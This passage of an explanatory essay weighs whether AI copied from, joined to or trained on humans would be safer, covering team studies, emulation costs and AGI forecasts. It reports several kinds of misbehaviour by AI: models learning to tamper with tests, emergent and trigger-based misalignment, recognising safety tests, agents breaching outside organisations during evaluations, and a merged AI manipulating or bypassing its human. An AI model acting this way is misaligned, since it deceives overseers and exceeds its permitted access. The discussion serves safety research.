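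Across the experiments, a person and an AI working together tended to outperform either one alone when the person was better at the task, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. When sorting pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 55%, and together they reached 69%. Pairs also did better at creating things than at making decisions, though far fewer experiments had tested creative work.

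A weaker partner can make a team less accurate than its stronger member alone. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a person 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. If she always knew which of them to believe, the pair would be right 97% of the time. If she overruled the AI in a random fifth of cases, they would be right only 86% of the time. She improves on the AI only if she is right more often than it is in the cases where she overrules it. She also has less to add as the AI gets better. If it were right 99% of the time, always knowing which of them to believe would raise the pair's accuracy only to 99.7%.

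Later AI systems haven't removed the problem. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult diagnostic cases. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

Members of the public did even worse. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, asked 1,298 people in Britain what might be wrong with a patient in a written scenario. The language models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using those models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used whatever methods they liked. Some model users left important details out of their questions. In many other conversations, the model mentioned a correct condition,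 but the person didn't include it in their answer.

A faster link might help with the missing details, since people type as little as they can, but it wouldn't help someone who has read the right answer and doesn't recognise it. Both medical studies tested models that are now old. Newer models might ask better questions, but they also widen the gap in ability between AI and people, and the meta-analysis suggests that people then have even more to gain by leaving the task to the AI.

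People can also misjudge whether working with AI helps them. In early 2025 the research organisation METR timed 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks, allowing AI tools on a random half. The programmers took 19% longer with the tools, yet afterwards believed the tools had made them 20% faster. METR has since said that newer tools probably speed programmers up, though it considers its follow-up data weak. The mistaken belief is still relevant to merging, because if programmers can't tell whether a separate program is slowing them down, they would find it even harder to judge one that felt like their own mind.

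### Chess teams

Chess is the longest-running example of people and computers working together. Vinge proposed such teams in 1993, and in 1998 Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match in which each could consult a chess program. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this time they drew 3–3. Kasparov lost much of his advantage because the programs could catch tactical mistakes.

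In 2005, two amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited their method, since they were good at getting the programs to examine the right positions and at deciding which program to trust. So for a time people did contribute to these teams, though more by managing the programs than by playing chess.

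Chess programs eventually needed less managing. Astral Codex Ten estimates that grandmasters helped them for about ten years, but this figure is rough and shouldn't be applied directly to medicine or politics. The period in which humans help may already be over in some kinds of work and may last much longer in others.

Chess also leaves out the main reason for wanting a human in a merged mind, which is that most important decisions require people to choose what to aim for. In chess, everyone wants to win and the rules define winning, so the person can contribute only skill. If a player preferred a beautiful loss to a dull win, she would have to tell even the best program. The decline of chess teams shows that a person's skill can become useless, but her preferences could still matter after that.

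### Whether the human part would stay

De Garis may therefore be right about computing power but wrong to conclude that the human part of a merged mind wouldn't matter. If the two halves start out equal and the machine's half doubles ten times, the human share falls from 50% to about 0.1%. But a steering wheel determines where a car goes without supplying any of its power, and a tiny human part could likewise be enough if the rest of the system did what that part wanted.

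niplav argues that an AI whose aims conflict with those of the person merged with it would have a reason to remove her, because she could interfere with its plans. It could do this without killing her, by phrasing its questions so that she always agreed or by sending urgent decisions around her because she was slow. Merging would then help only if the AI already tolerated her, so somebody would have had to do much of the work of alignment beforehand.

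Neither the implant trials nor the team experiments tested whether a person could restrain an AI whose aims conflict with their own. A cursor has no aims that conflict with its user's, and the AI in the team experiments only offered advice. Researchers could investigate this without implants by giving an AI agent a goal, letting a person veto its actions, and counting how often it gets around the veto. Good results would be less encouraging about a superintelligence than about that agent, because a superintelligence might accept a veto only until it was strong enough to ignore one.

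The AI's owner might remove the person first. A 2017 article in The Conversation predicted that people would be useful in such systems at first, but that there would be less and less reason to include them as the machines improved. A company that noticed its human supervisors were making the results worse would be under pressure to drop them, even if they were the only safeguard.

### Better thinking and better data

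Implants might still be worth having even if nobody ever merged with AI. niplav lists ways they could improve human thinking, such as letting people look up facts mid-conversation, hold about eleven things in mind instead of seven, or pass a whole explanation to someone else at once. People with these abilities might be better at making AI safe.

No trial has yet shown an improvement of this kind. Arbaugh has gone back to studying neuroscience and Harrell works full time, but their implants restored their access to computers and conversation rather than making them cleverer. Cleverer people could also build dangerous AI sooner, so niplav sees a benefit mainly if implants made people wiser too, or if a company with a long lead supplied them only to safety researchers.

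Implants could also provide better data about what people value. Today an AI learns this from what people write and how they rate its answers, and both can be careless or insincere. A brain recording might show how strongly someone felt, or that she approved a plan without paying attention to it.

It is hard to decide which brain signals represent a person's values. The implants described here record intended movements and speech, not approval. Even a device that could measure desire directly might measure the wrong thing. In a patient with an opioid addiction, it would detect an intense craving for the drug, while the patient would say that she wanted above all to be rid of that craving. niplav doubts that the brain stores people's ultimate aims separately from their habits and plans, in a form that an AI could use. If it doesn't, the best evidence of what people want on reflection may still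 be what they say after thinking about it, which they communicate at 10 bits per second or less.

A more modest use of implants seems more promising. An implant could detect when a supervisor was tired, confused or approving things without understanding them, and stop the AI until she had rested. This would make people better at overseeing AI, and it would work equally well if the AI had no human part. After collecting the arguments about brain-computer interfaces, niplav thought somewhat better of them, by a factor of perhaps 1.5, but still preferred research into how AI systems work internally.

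## What AI trained on human data shows about inheriting human values

Uploads don't exist and implants carry little information, but AI trained on human writing is already in daily use, so researchers can check what it has inherited. If training on human writing passed on people's values along with their knowledge, AI would be human in the way that matters for survival without brain scans or surgery.

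### The case for calling language models partly human

Hanson argues for this view in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). He uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of a person shape their behaviour and that of their descendants. He thinks most human genes in this sense have been in culture rather than DNA for at least the last ten thousand years. People want AIs that can share their world, so they are giving AIs tendencies to express and value things such as laughter, friendship, law and liberty. AIs that help to build later AIs will tend to pass on these tendencies.

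He compares people who fear AI to people who would forbid anyone to leave Earth in case a future space civilisation attacked it. But settlers in space would take human brains with them, including whatever makes parents love their children. An AI gets only as much of this as shows up in its training data.

Hanson also writes as if anything that expresses a value must have it. A language model can express friendship, but that doesn't show that it values friendship, since a novelist can express a murderer's jealousy without feeling it. One reader of *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* objected that AIs think, "but not like we do".

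The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues think language models are more like libraries than children. *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* explains their view that a model gives people access to compressed patterns in human culture, and that its huge training runs are nothing like the way children learn. A library holds the writings of both good and bad people but has no motives of its own. The comparison fits a model that only completes text better than it fits an agent that developers have trained to carry out tasks.

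### Imitation, then results

The first stage of training is next-word prediction. (Strictly, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Its error on each word is:

error = −ln(probability the model gave to the word that came next)

If the text reads "She returned the wallet to its owner" and the model gave "owner" a probability of 80%, the error on that word is about 0.22. If it gave "owner" only 10%, the error is about 2.3. Training adjusts the model to reduce its average error, and the model learns a lot about what people know and how they behave in the process. But predicting a thief's next sentence reduces the error just as much as predicting an honest woman's.

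The second stage is reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. When the score comes from people's ratings, human judgement still shapes the result. For mathematics and programming, a computer often scores the model's work by checking the answer or running a test, regardless of whether a person would have got there the same way.

Suppose a model has to repair a faulty program. It tries honestly in 999 of every 1,000 attempts and tampers with the test in the other one. Honest attempts pass 30% of the time and tampering passes 90%. If each round of training weights each strategy by how often it passes, the ratio of tampering to honest work triples every round. Tampering makes up about 69% of attempts after seven rounds and 98% after ten.

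Human data affects where this process starts. A model that had learned from people to tamper only once in a million attempts would take about six more rounds to reach the same point. The delay could help if developers used it to notice and penalise the tampering, but the human starting point wouldn't stop the process by itself.

Developers often hold the model close to its starting point by training it to maximise something like this:

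reward − β × (distance from the model that imitates text)

A large β keeps the model's behaviour near what it learned from human writing but limits how much it can improve, while a small β lets the reward dominate. This is a problem for the hope that human data will make a superintelligence safe. A model that imitated people perfectly would know more than any one person but still write like people. To go far beyond them, it would probably need a lot of training on results, the kind of training that depends least on human examples.

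### Predicting what people choose

Centaur is the largest attempt to make a language model behave like people in experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and trained it further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made over ten million choices. They added new parameters equal to 0.15% of the original model's, and scored the model only on how well it predicted the people's choices.

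They then tested Centaur on participants whose data they had held back. Its average error, measured as above, was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models psychologists designed for particular experiments. In other words, Centaur typically gave about 64% probability to the option a person chose, while the others gave 56% or 57%.

Centaur also beat Llama in experiments unlike those it had trained on, such as logic problems based on a law school admission test. In one game, participants had to predict another player's moves. Centaur was right 64% of the time when the other player was human and 35% when it was an artificial agent, and human participants showed a similar pattern.

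Centaur's internal activity also came to resemble brain activity a little more closely. Binz and colleagues used brain scans of 94 people, who each made 300 choices, and tried to predict the activity in each brain region from the activity inside the model. Centaur's activity gave better predictions than Llama's, although nobody had trained Centaur on brain data. A second comparison used scans of five people who each read 1,000 sentences. For that comparison, the published version, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), reports an average gain of only 0.007 on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation.

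A model can predict behaviour well without producing it as a person does. Science (2025) reported critics' complaints that Centaur could recall far more digits than people can and gave superhuman reaction times. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks on which Centaur fitted people best and removed the information it should have needed. In one version, they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J". A model that followed this order would have stopped resembling the participants, but Centaur still predicted their choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. When they deleted everything except the sequence of past choices, Centaur still beat the specialised models on two tasks.

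Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical cues, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate answers. It did better with the full text, though, so its answers depended at least partly on the task. But even if Centaur predicted human choices perfectly, that would tell us little about whether it had inherited human values. Most of the experiments concern learning and decision-making, such as working out which of two slot machines pays more, and a model that predicted every human choice would also predict the selfish ones.

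### A workspace that nobody designed

A more surprising likeness is in how a model organises its processing. According to *global workspace theory*, specialised circuits do most of the brain's work unconsciously, and people are conscious of the small part that the brain broadcasts to all those circuits at once. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's own models.

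They looked for internal activity that makes the model ready to use a particular word, whether immediately or later. A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each layer, they measured how a small change in its activity would alter the activity of the final layer, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

J = average of (change in final activity ÷ change in this layer's activity)

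The averaging removes effects that are specific to one text. Applying J to a layer's activity at any moment gives a list of words that the model is ready to use. Gurnee and colleagues call the activity that corresponds to these words the J-space. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in any layer.

This small part, the J-space, has a large effect on the model's answers. When the model had chosen soccer as its sport without naming it, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the activity for "soccer" with that for "rugby", and the model reported that it had been thinking of rugby. They also split the model's representation of each concept into the parts inside and outside the J-space. Swapping only the inside part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the outside part, which made up over 90% of the representation.

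In another test, researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model was reading a Spanish passage. The model then identified the language as French and gave the franc as the country's old currency, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. People show a similar division when they speak grammatically without thinking about grammar. Telling the model to ignore a concept also made that concept appear in the J-space more often than not mentioning it at all.

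Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, welcome the result as a landmark. The two neuroscientists helped develop global workspace theory and think consciousness consists of this kind of access to information, so they take the likeness seriously. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences.

Dehaene and Naccache also list large differences between Claude and the human brain. Loops between brain regions keep the human workspace active, whereas Claude processes each word in a single pass from the first layer to the last. Claude has no body that could signal pleasure or pain, and a conversation leaves no lasting change in its connections. These differences matter for values because a workspace lets a mind use information flexibly but doesn't supply the innate drives that Byrnes believes are behind human kindness.

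Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the workspace could be a universal solution, reached by both brains and machines, to the problem of flexible thinking. If so, Claude may not have inherited its workspace from people. An AI that had never seen human writing might develop one too, so finding one in Claude would not be evidence that human data makes AI human.

The same structure can also represent deceit. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the J-space contained the words "secretly" and "trick". In some safety tests it contained "fake" or "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the test. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed that recognition, the model showed harmful tendencies it had not shown before.

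Still, this is better evidence for the benefit claim than a friendly conversation. Because the model learned from human language, some of its reasoning is in words that people can read, and developers may be able to influence it through those words. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. It then behaved better even when nobody interrupted, and most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed those principles from its J-space. A serious limitation is that the method, in its basic form, finds only concepts that match a single token in the model's vocabulary, so it could miss a plan that no human word describes.

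### One bad habit

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model to do one bad thing may change much of its character, whereas a character inherited from a person should stay mostly intact. They trained a model to write code with security flaws and not warn the user. In conversations that had nothing to do with code, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, which they called *emergent misalignment*.

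A small amount of training on flawed code made a model behave badly in other ways too, whereas cutting corners at work doesn't normally turn a human programmer into a Nazi. One explanation is that the model had learned from human writing how various kinds of characters talk, and the flawed code made it more likely to play a villain. If so, the bad behaviour is itself human in origin, because human data supplied the villain as well as the helpful assistant.

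Later work makes the character look even less unified. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of flawed code and ordinary helpful conversations. When the prompt didn't mention code, under 0.4% of the model's answers were misaligned, even when flawed code made up 90% of the mixture. But when they asked the same questions and told the model to write its answers as Python code, a mixture with only 20% flawed code produced misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

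They got a similar result when they trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes containing poison and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, even though the user hadn't asked for a recipe.

Training the model afterwards on 10,000 examples of good conduct hid the problem from standard tests without removing it. Another remedy is to tell the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable in this case, so that it doesn't learn to behave badly in general. This also left triggers for the bad behaviour, and sometimes an instruction with the opposite meaning set it off. The effect was weaker when the training examples came from the model itself.

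People behave differently in different settings too. Someone can be kind at home and cruel at work, but others can usually understand why. It would be hard to predict that asking someone to write in a particular format would change their morals.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that narrow training changes a model's answers to some questions much more than others. They could partly predict which ones from the model's internal activity before that training. So what a model learned earlier influences how later training changes it, which gives some support to people who think a human starting point matters.

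### What models prefer and what agents do

Another approach is to ask models what they value. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had language models choose between many pairs of outcomes and checked whether the choices fitted a single scale of preferences. Larger models' choices fitted better. Some of the preferences were unwelcome. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that a life in one country was worth more than a life in another. Few people would endorse that on reflection, though people often act as if it were true.

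Such findings may partly reflect how researchers ask their questions. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that small changes in a question's layout could alter a model's apparent cultural values. This instability is not very reassuring, though, because a model whose values depend on layout has not reliably inherited anyone's values.

AI agents' actions with real tools are more revealing than their statements. In 2026 OpenAI reported that its own agents had probably carried out an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. METR investigated and judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during evaluations that people had set up wrongly.

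These agents had learned from vast amounts of human writing about law, property and trust, and still went beyond the targets they were given. This fits the account of reinforcement learning above, in which a model learns to pursue a score by whatever means work. But the incidents are weak evidence about what such agents would do in ordinary use. The agents were taking hacking tests, so breaking into computers was close to what their testers wanted, and human hackers have also gone beyond their targets.

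### Training on brain recordings

Some researchers want to get closer to the source and train AI on brain activity as well as on words. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed the options in their roadmap *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024). They include fine-tuning AI systems on brain recordings, and working out from such recordings what goals guide the brain's own learning. In the simplest version of the first idea, training tries to reduce two things at once:

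total error = error on the task + λ × mismatch with the brain recordings

λ is the weight given to the recordings. Li and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, tried a version of this with mice. They recorded neurons in the visual cortex while the mice looked at pictures, then trained an image classifier to treat two pictures as similar when the mice's neurons responded to them similarly. The classifier became better at recognising distorted pictures. More recently, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva fine-tuned speech models on brain scans of people listening to stories, and the models improved at tasks that depend on meaning.

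These results suggest that brain recordings contain useful information that the usual training data lacks. But they concern seeing and understanding speech, and don't show that an AI can acquire honesty or concern for others this way. To teach honesty, researchers might record people's brain activity while they resist a temptation to cheat, then train an AI to match it. The AI could learn to reproduce that activity without changing how it behaves, much as somebody can feel guilty and cheat anyway.

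The small amount of brain data is another problem. The 94 people whose brain scans Binz and colleagues used made a total of 28,200 choices, while Centaur learned from over ten million. A sensible trial would give one model real brain recordings, a second the same recordings in scrambled order, and a third extra examples of human behaviour that cost as much to collect. If the first model weren't more honest than the other two in new situations, the recordings would not have been worth their cost.

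Neuroscience may be more useful for checking AI than for training it. Dehaene and Naccache suggested giving Claude tests that psychologists use to study conscious control in people. In one, the model read about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and had to name either the country or a different one. When Anthropic's researchers removed "France" from the early part of the workspace, the model could still name France when asked for the country, but it wrongly named France about five times as often when asked for a different one. Engineers can learn from this where one kind of self-restraint happens in the model. A test like this needs no brain recordings and would work on an AI with no human origins if it had a similar workspace.

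### Compared with what?

AI models trained on human data clearly acquire human knowledge and a human manner. The evidence that they also acquire human motives is much weaker, because a little further training or an odd cue can change how a model treats people without making it less fluent. niplav was probably right to trust human imitations less than uploads, which would at least contain the mechanisms that produce a person's motives.

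A defender of human data can reply that language models should be compared with equally capable AI that has never seen human writing, rather than with decent people. Such an AI might have no idea of fairness or cruelty and get its aims entirely from whatever its makers rewarded. It would also be harder to instruct. But it would have no villains to imitate and would know much less about deceiving people.

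Researchers could test this by building agents that differ only in what they learn from at first:

- The first learns from ordinary human writing.
- The second learns from the same amount of machine-generated data with no people in it.
- The third learns from factual writing about people, without fiction, advice or moral argument.

All three would then go through reinforcement learning in a simulated town, where they would earn rewards for useful work and could sometimes earn more by harming residents in ways the scorer didn't detect. The researchers would train each agent until all three did the honest work equally well, so that an agent wouldn't seem kind just because it was less capable. They would then count how often each agent harmed residents in new situations, and look at the worst cases as well as the average.

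If the first agent did less harm than the second, human writing would have helped. Comparing the first agent with the third would show whether the help came from knowing facts about people or from reading what people care about. The researchers should then continue the reinforcement learning and count the harms again. If the first agent's advantage lasted through much more training, that would be good evidence that human data can pass on motives. If the advantage shrank steadily, human data would have improved the agent's behavior at the start but given little protection later.

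Nobody appears to have run this comparison on systems as capable as today's leading models, and it would be difficult. Those models are so capable mainly because they were trained on human writing. An agent trained without it might need far more training to catch up, and the extra training could itself change how the agent behaves. Small agents in simple worlds would be easier to match in capability. Comparing them could show whether the advantage fades with training, but the result might not apply to a superintelligence.

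## How likely partly human AI is to arrive in time

AI trained on human writing already exists, so only the timing of AI copied from human minds or joined to them is in doubt. Most published forecasts are for copying minds. Companies that want to merge people with AI have said little about timing, and Merge Labs says only that it is thinking in decades.

### The small-chance objection as a sum

In full, the small-chance objection has three steps:

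1. Uploads or merged people will probably not exist before somebody builds superintelligence by another route.
2. Even if they do, they may fail to protect humanity.
3. So if humanity can't survive without them, it probably won't survive.

This doesn't show that the necessity claim is false. A patient can need a drug that nobody will finish developing in time. But it does mean that the claim, if true, is mostly bad news. How bad depends on four probabilities:

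chance of survival = P(human origin) × P(survival with it) + P(no human origin) × P(survival without it)

Here "human origin" means that the first superintelligence is copied from or joined to a human mind. The formula assumes that somebody builds a superintelligence.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI has a 5% chance of being partly human in origin, and that humanity's chance of survival is 60% if it is and 1% if it isn't. The first case contributes 3% and the second just under 1%, so humanity's overall chance of survival is about 4%. If the chance of survival without human origin is instead 50%, the total is about 50%, and uploads hardly affect it.

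Each percentage point added to P(human origin) raises the total chance of survival in proportion to the gap between the two survival chances, by 0.59 points for the pessimist and 0.10 points for the optimist. People who accept the necessity claim therefore have the most reason to pursue uploads, even though a small chance of uploads gives them little reassurance. Doubling the chance of human origin to 10% would raise the pessimist's total from about 4% to about 7%, and the optimist's only from 50.5% to 51%.

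Side effects also do less harm under the pessimist's estimates. Suppose the research that adds one point to P(human origin) also helps other AI developers, and so cuts the chance of survival without human origin by a hundredth of its value. The overall chance of survival then gains 0.10 points and loses about 0.47 under the optimist's estimates, while it gains 0.59 and loses about 0.01 under the pessimist's.

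However, the same pessimist should be even keener to prevent superintelligence altogether. If a world that never built it had a 95% chance of surviving its other dangers, each percentage point cut from the chance that somebody builds it would add about 0.91 points to humanity's chance of survival. Working on emulation is the better choice only if its probability is much easier to raise.

Some of the gap between 60% and 1% should also be credited to cooperation, not uploads. A world in which uploads arrive first has probably held back other AI for years, which takes unusual cooperation. Such a world might have had a 40% chance with any kind of AI. In that case, uploads would add only 20 percentage points, and cooperation would account for the rest.

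### What emulation would cost, and when it might come

Max Schons, who led the project behind the 2025 report on brain emulation, gives his own estimates in the Asimov Press essay. If researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the dates could slip by ten years for the mouse and by 20 to 50 years for the human. That would put the first human emulation between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

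Schons's budget depends on prices continuing to fall. Tracing the wiring of one neuron cost about $16,500 for the first worm and costs about $100 in recent projects on small animals. To map a human brain for $1 billion, researchers would have to cut the price to about one cent per neuron. Schons expects the first human map alone to cost about $100 billion with today's equipment, which is more than he hopes the entire emulation will cost by the late 2040s.

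Estimates of the time and cost of mapping a mouse brain have fallen quickly before. A 2023 Wellcome Trust report estimated that a map could take up to 17 years and that paying people to correct the tracing would cost $7–21 billion. Schons now thinks it could be done in about five years for $100 million. Neither plan has produced a map yet, so the lower figures are untested.

Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would be generic rather than copies of a trusted person. A generic human mind might have ordinary human drives, but it would have no past to examine, so nobody could choose it for its good character as the engineers chose Ruth. He considers copying a particular person a further, more speculative step, and gives no date for it.

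Others who expect human emulation broadly agree on the timing. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published in May 2026, describes human emulation as probably a few decades away, with emulations of a fly and a young zebrafish possible in three to eight years. One of the institute's researchers co-wrote the 2025 report, so the two estimates are not independent. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest in their project summary that governments, philanthropists and companies might form a coalition for human emulation in "about a decade or more", with a budget of at least $10 billion.

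Older forecasts put whole brain emulation even later. AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* reports that Anders Sandberg's median date was 2064 and that Robin Hanson guessed it would arrive within a century. These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest because brain mapping and AI have both advanced a great deal.

By 2023 some advocates were worried that other AI would arrive first. Foresight Institute's *Neurotech workshops reports* says that shorter AI timelines led people to ask whether emulation or brain-computer interfaces could be sped up enough to reduce the danger. Foresight Institute's *2023 WBE Workshop Report* lists a talk by David Dalrymple on rethinking uploading "given 10-year AI timelines", and one by Sandberg whose title ends "Too Little, Too Late?" Schons took up the subject mainly to reduce the risks from advanced AI, but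 he is now less certain that emulation would help, because AI has developed so fast.

### How many computers one person would need

Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain", because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs. The 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom gave a range of 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> calculations per second for a human brain, which differ by a factor of a million billion.

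*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the 2026 memo that also estimated spillover, gives a much narrower range. Its author estimates that emulating one person in real time would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, powerful Nvidia chips for AI data centres. The author used Claude for these figures too, so they need checking against the 2025 report.

The memo starts from one of the report's scenarios, in which each neuron has five compartments and synapses change briefly with use. Simulating this takes about 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> calculations per second. According to the memo, brain simulations can't use the H100's fastest circuits, which leaves about 6.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> calculations per second on each chip. The simulation would therefore need about 200,000 chips.

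The author then avoids most of that computing by updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it. Zanichelli and colleagues agree that this could cut the calculations by several orders of magnitude, though they warn that the savings shrink in large, busy networks. Memory then becomes the limit, because the chips have to store every synapse, even idle ones. The memo's estimate is 3 to 5 petabytes, which would take 37,500 to 62,500 H100 chips at 80 gigabytes each.

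The top of the memo's range is reasonable, but the bottom isn't well supported. To get down to 10,000 or 20,000 chips, engineers would have to delete a large share of the weakest synapses, and nobody has shown that a brain would still work properly without them. The memo also adds an allowance for long-term learning, which the report's scenarios leave out, but that allowance is a guess because researchers don't know the update rules.

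The memo also says that 20 microscopes took about four years to scan a mouse brain, but no such scan has happened. Schons gives a similar figure, 20 microscopes for about five years, as a projection from the Wellcome Trust report.

The closest real test was in 2024, when researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 chips. The simulation ran at 1/120th of real speed. The researchers guessed much of the wiring from a brain scan, and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of the synapses a real one has.

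Uploads might not run much faster than people either. The program has to update all its neurons every tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and all the chips must finish each step before any can begin the next. To run at *N* times human speed, each step must take no longer than:

100 ÷ *N* microseconds

The memo's author estimates that the neuron calculations alone take about 11 microseconds on 20,000 chips. That is within the 20-microsecond limit for running at five times human speed, with some time left for the chips to communicate, but it exceeds the 10-microsecond limit for ten times human speed.

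At $2 per chip per hour, one upload would cost about $40,000 an hour. If it ran at five times human speed, each hour of its thinking would cost $8,000, about 40 times the memo's hourly figure for a senior professional. The memo uses a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. One per cent of them would run 50 uploads. Over four years at five times human speed, those uploads would do 1,000 person-years of work, which is useful but far less than a civilisation of researchers would do.

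An AI might match human ability with much less computing power than an upload needs. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Joe Carlsmith's estimate that 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second are enough for brain-like competence. On paper, a single H100 chip can reach that speed if the program can use its fastest circuits. Carlsmith's figure is very uncertain, but if it is even roughly right, copying a particular brain in detail takes thousands of times more computing power than matching its abilities. Future chips would make both uploads and other AI cheaper.

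### When other AI might come

Forecasts for other AI vary partly because forecasters define their targets differently. Most forecasts are for artificial general intelligence, which would come before superintelligence or at about the same time.

In late July 2026, the forecasts on Metaculus, a website where members of the public make predictions, were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". To count as weakly general, a single system must pass tests that include a conversation test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The general AI system must pass harder tests, including assembling a model car and holding a long conversation with judges who are trying to identify it as a machine.

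The Forecasting Research Institute used a more demanding definition of AGI in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), requiring it to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Together, the experts' answers imply very roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

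The AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios for advanced AI, expects rapid change. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that the length of task AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. If that continued, AI would go from completing week-long tasks to year-long ones in about two years. The trend may not last that long.

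If Metaculus's forecast of 2032 is right, Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is about 16 years too late. If the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are right about 2050, his date is just in time, but a delay of even a few years would make it too late.

Most researchers expect AGI to arrive before emulation. AISafety.info compares emulation to building a mechanical bird, since engineers who understood bird flight well enough to attempt one could sooner have built a fixed-wing aeroplane. The memo's claim that basically everyone who has thought about it expects AGI first is too strong, because in 2024 Hanson still expected emulated people to come before other cheap AGI, according to AISafety.info.

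### Short and long timelines

AGI may arrive either fairly soon or much later, with less chance of anything in between. In *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, Koene (2024) bases this view on an argument by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner expected the effective computing power behind AI to grow about 100,000-fold in four years, whereas ordinary chip progress once brought 10- to 30-fold growth in a decade. Developers can't sustain that pace once a single computing cluster costs between $100 billion and $1 trillion. If they haven't built AGI by about the early 2030s, progress should slow sharply.

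Uploads have a realistic chance of coming first only if timelines are long. The table below uses the earlier survival chances and made-up chances of uploads arriving in time, 1% if timelines are short and 30% if they are long.

| Timelines | Uploads arrive in time | Survival, if 1% without them | Survival, if 50% without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1% | 1.6% | 50.1% |
| Long | 30% | 18.7% | 53% |

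Someone who thinks short timelines are four times as likely as long ones would put the overall chance of uploads arriving in time at 6.8%, with 6 of those percentage points coming from long timelines. Emulation research therefore helps mainly if AI takes a long time to arrive. Someone who accepts the necessity claim should still fund it, because they expect almost everyone to die on short timelines whether or not they do.

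### Whether AI could speed up emulation

Optimists reply that AI will do much of the work. It has already made one step, correcting the tracing of neurons, much faster. People took over 3.5 hours to correct each neuron in a small piece of human brain, and at that rate a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours. Zanichelli and colleagues report that PATHFINDER, a tracing system from Google, made such corrections 84 times as fast in tests on high-quality images. Even at that speed, a whole brain would take nearly two million person-years, so the software would have to improve until it needed almost no human help, as many researchers expect it will.

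Schons doubts that gains like this will carry through the whole project, which has dozens of interdependent steps and involves waiting for chemicals to soak into tissue and animals to grow. If getting to a human emulation would take 22 years from 2026, and AI could instantly do the 60% that is desk work, the remaining laboratory work would still take almost nine years and finish in about 2035. That is much sooner than 2048, but still too late if superintelligence arrives in 2032.

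More capable AI could help with the laboratory work too, by designing better experiments and running thousands of them at once. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates how long each stage would take after AGI arrives:

- Working out how neurons respond and learn would take 3 to 12 months, partly because each batch of laboratory-grown neurons needs 1 to 3 months to mature.
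- Scanning, emulating and checking at least one mouse would take 2 to 4 months.
- Scanning a human brain and rebuilding it as a program would take another 2 to 4 months.

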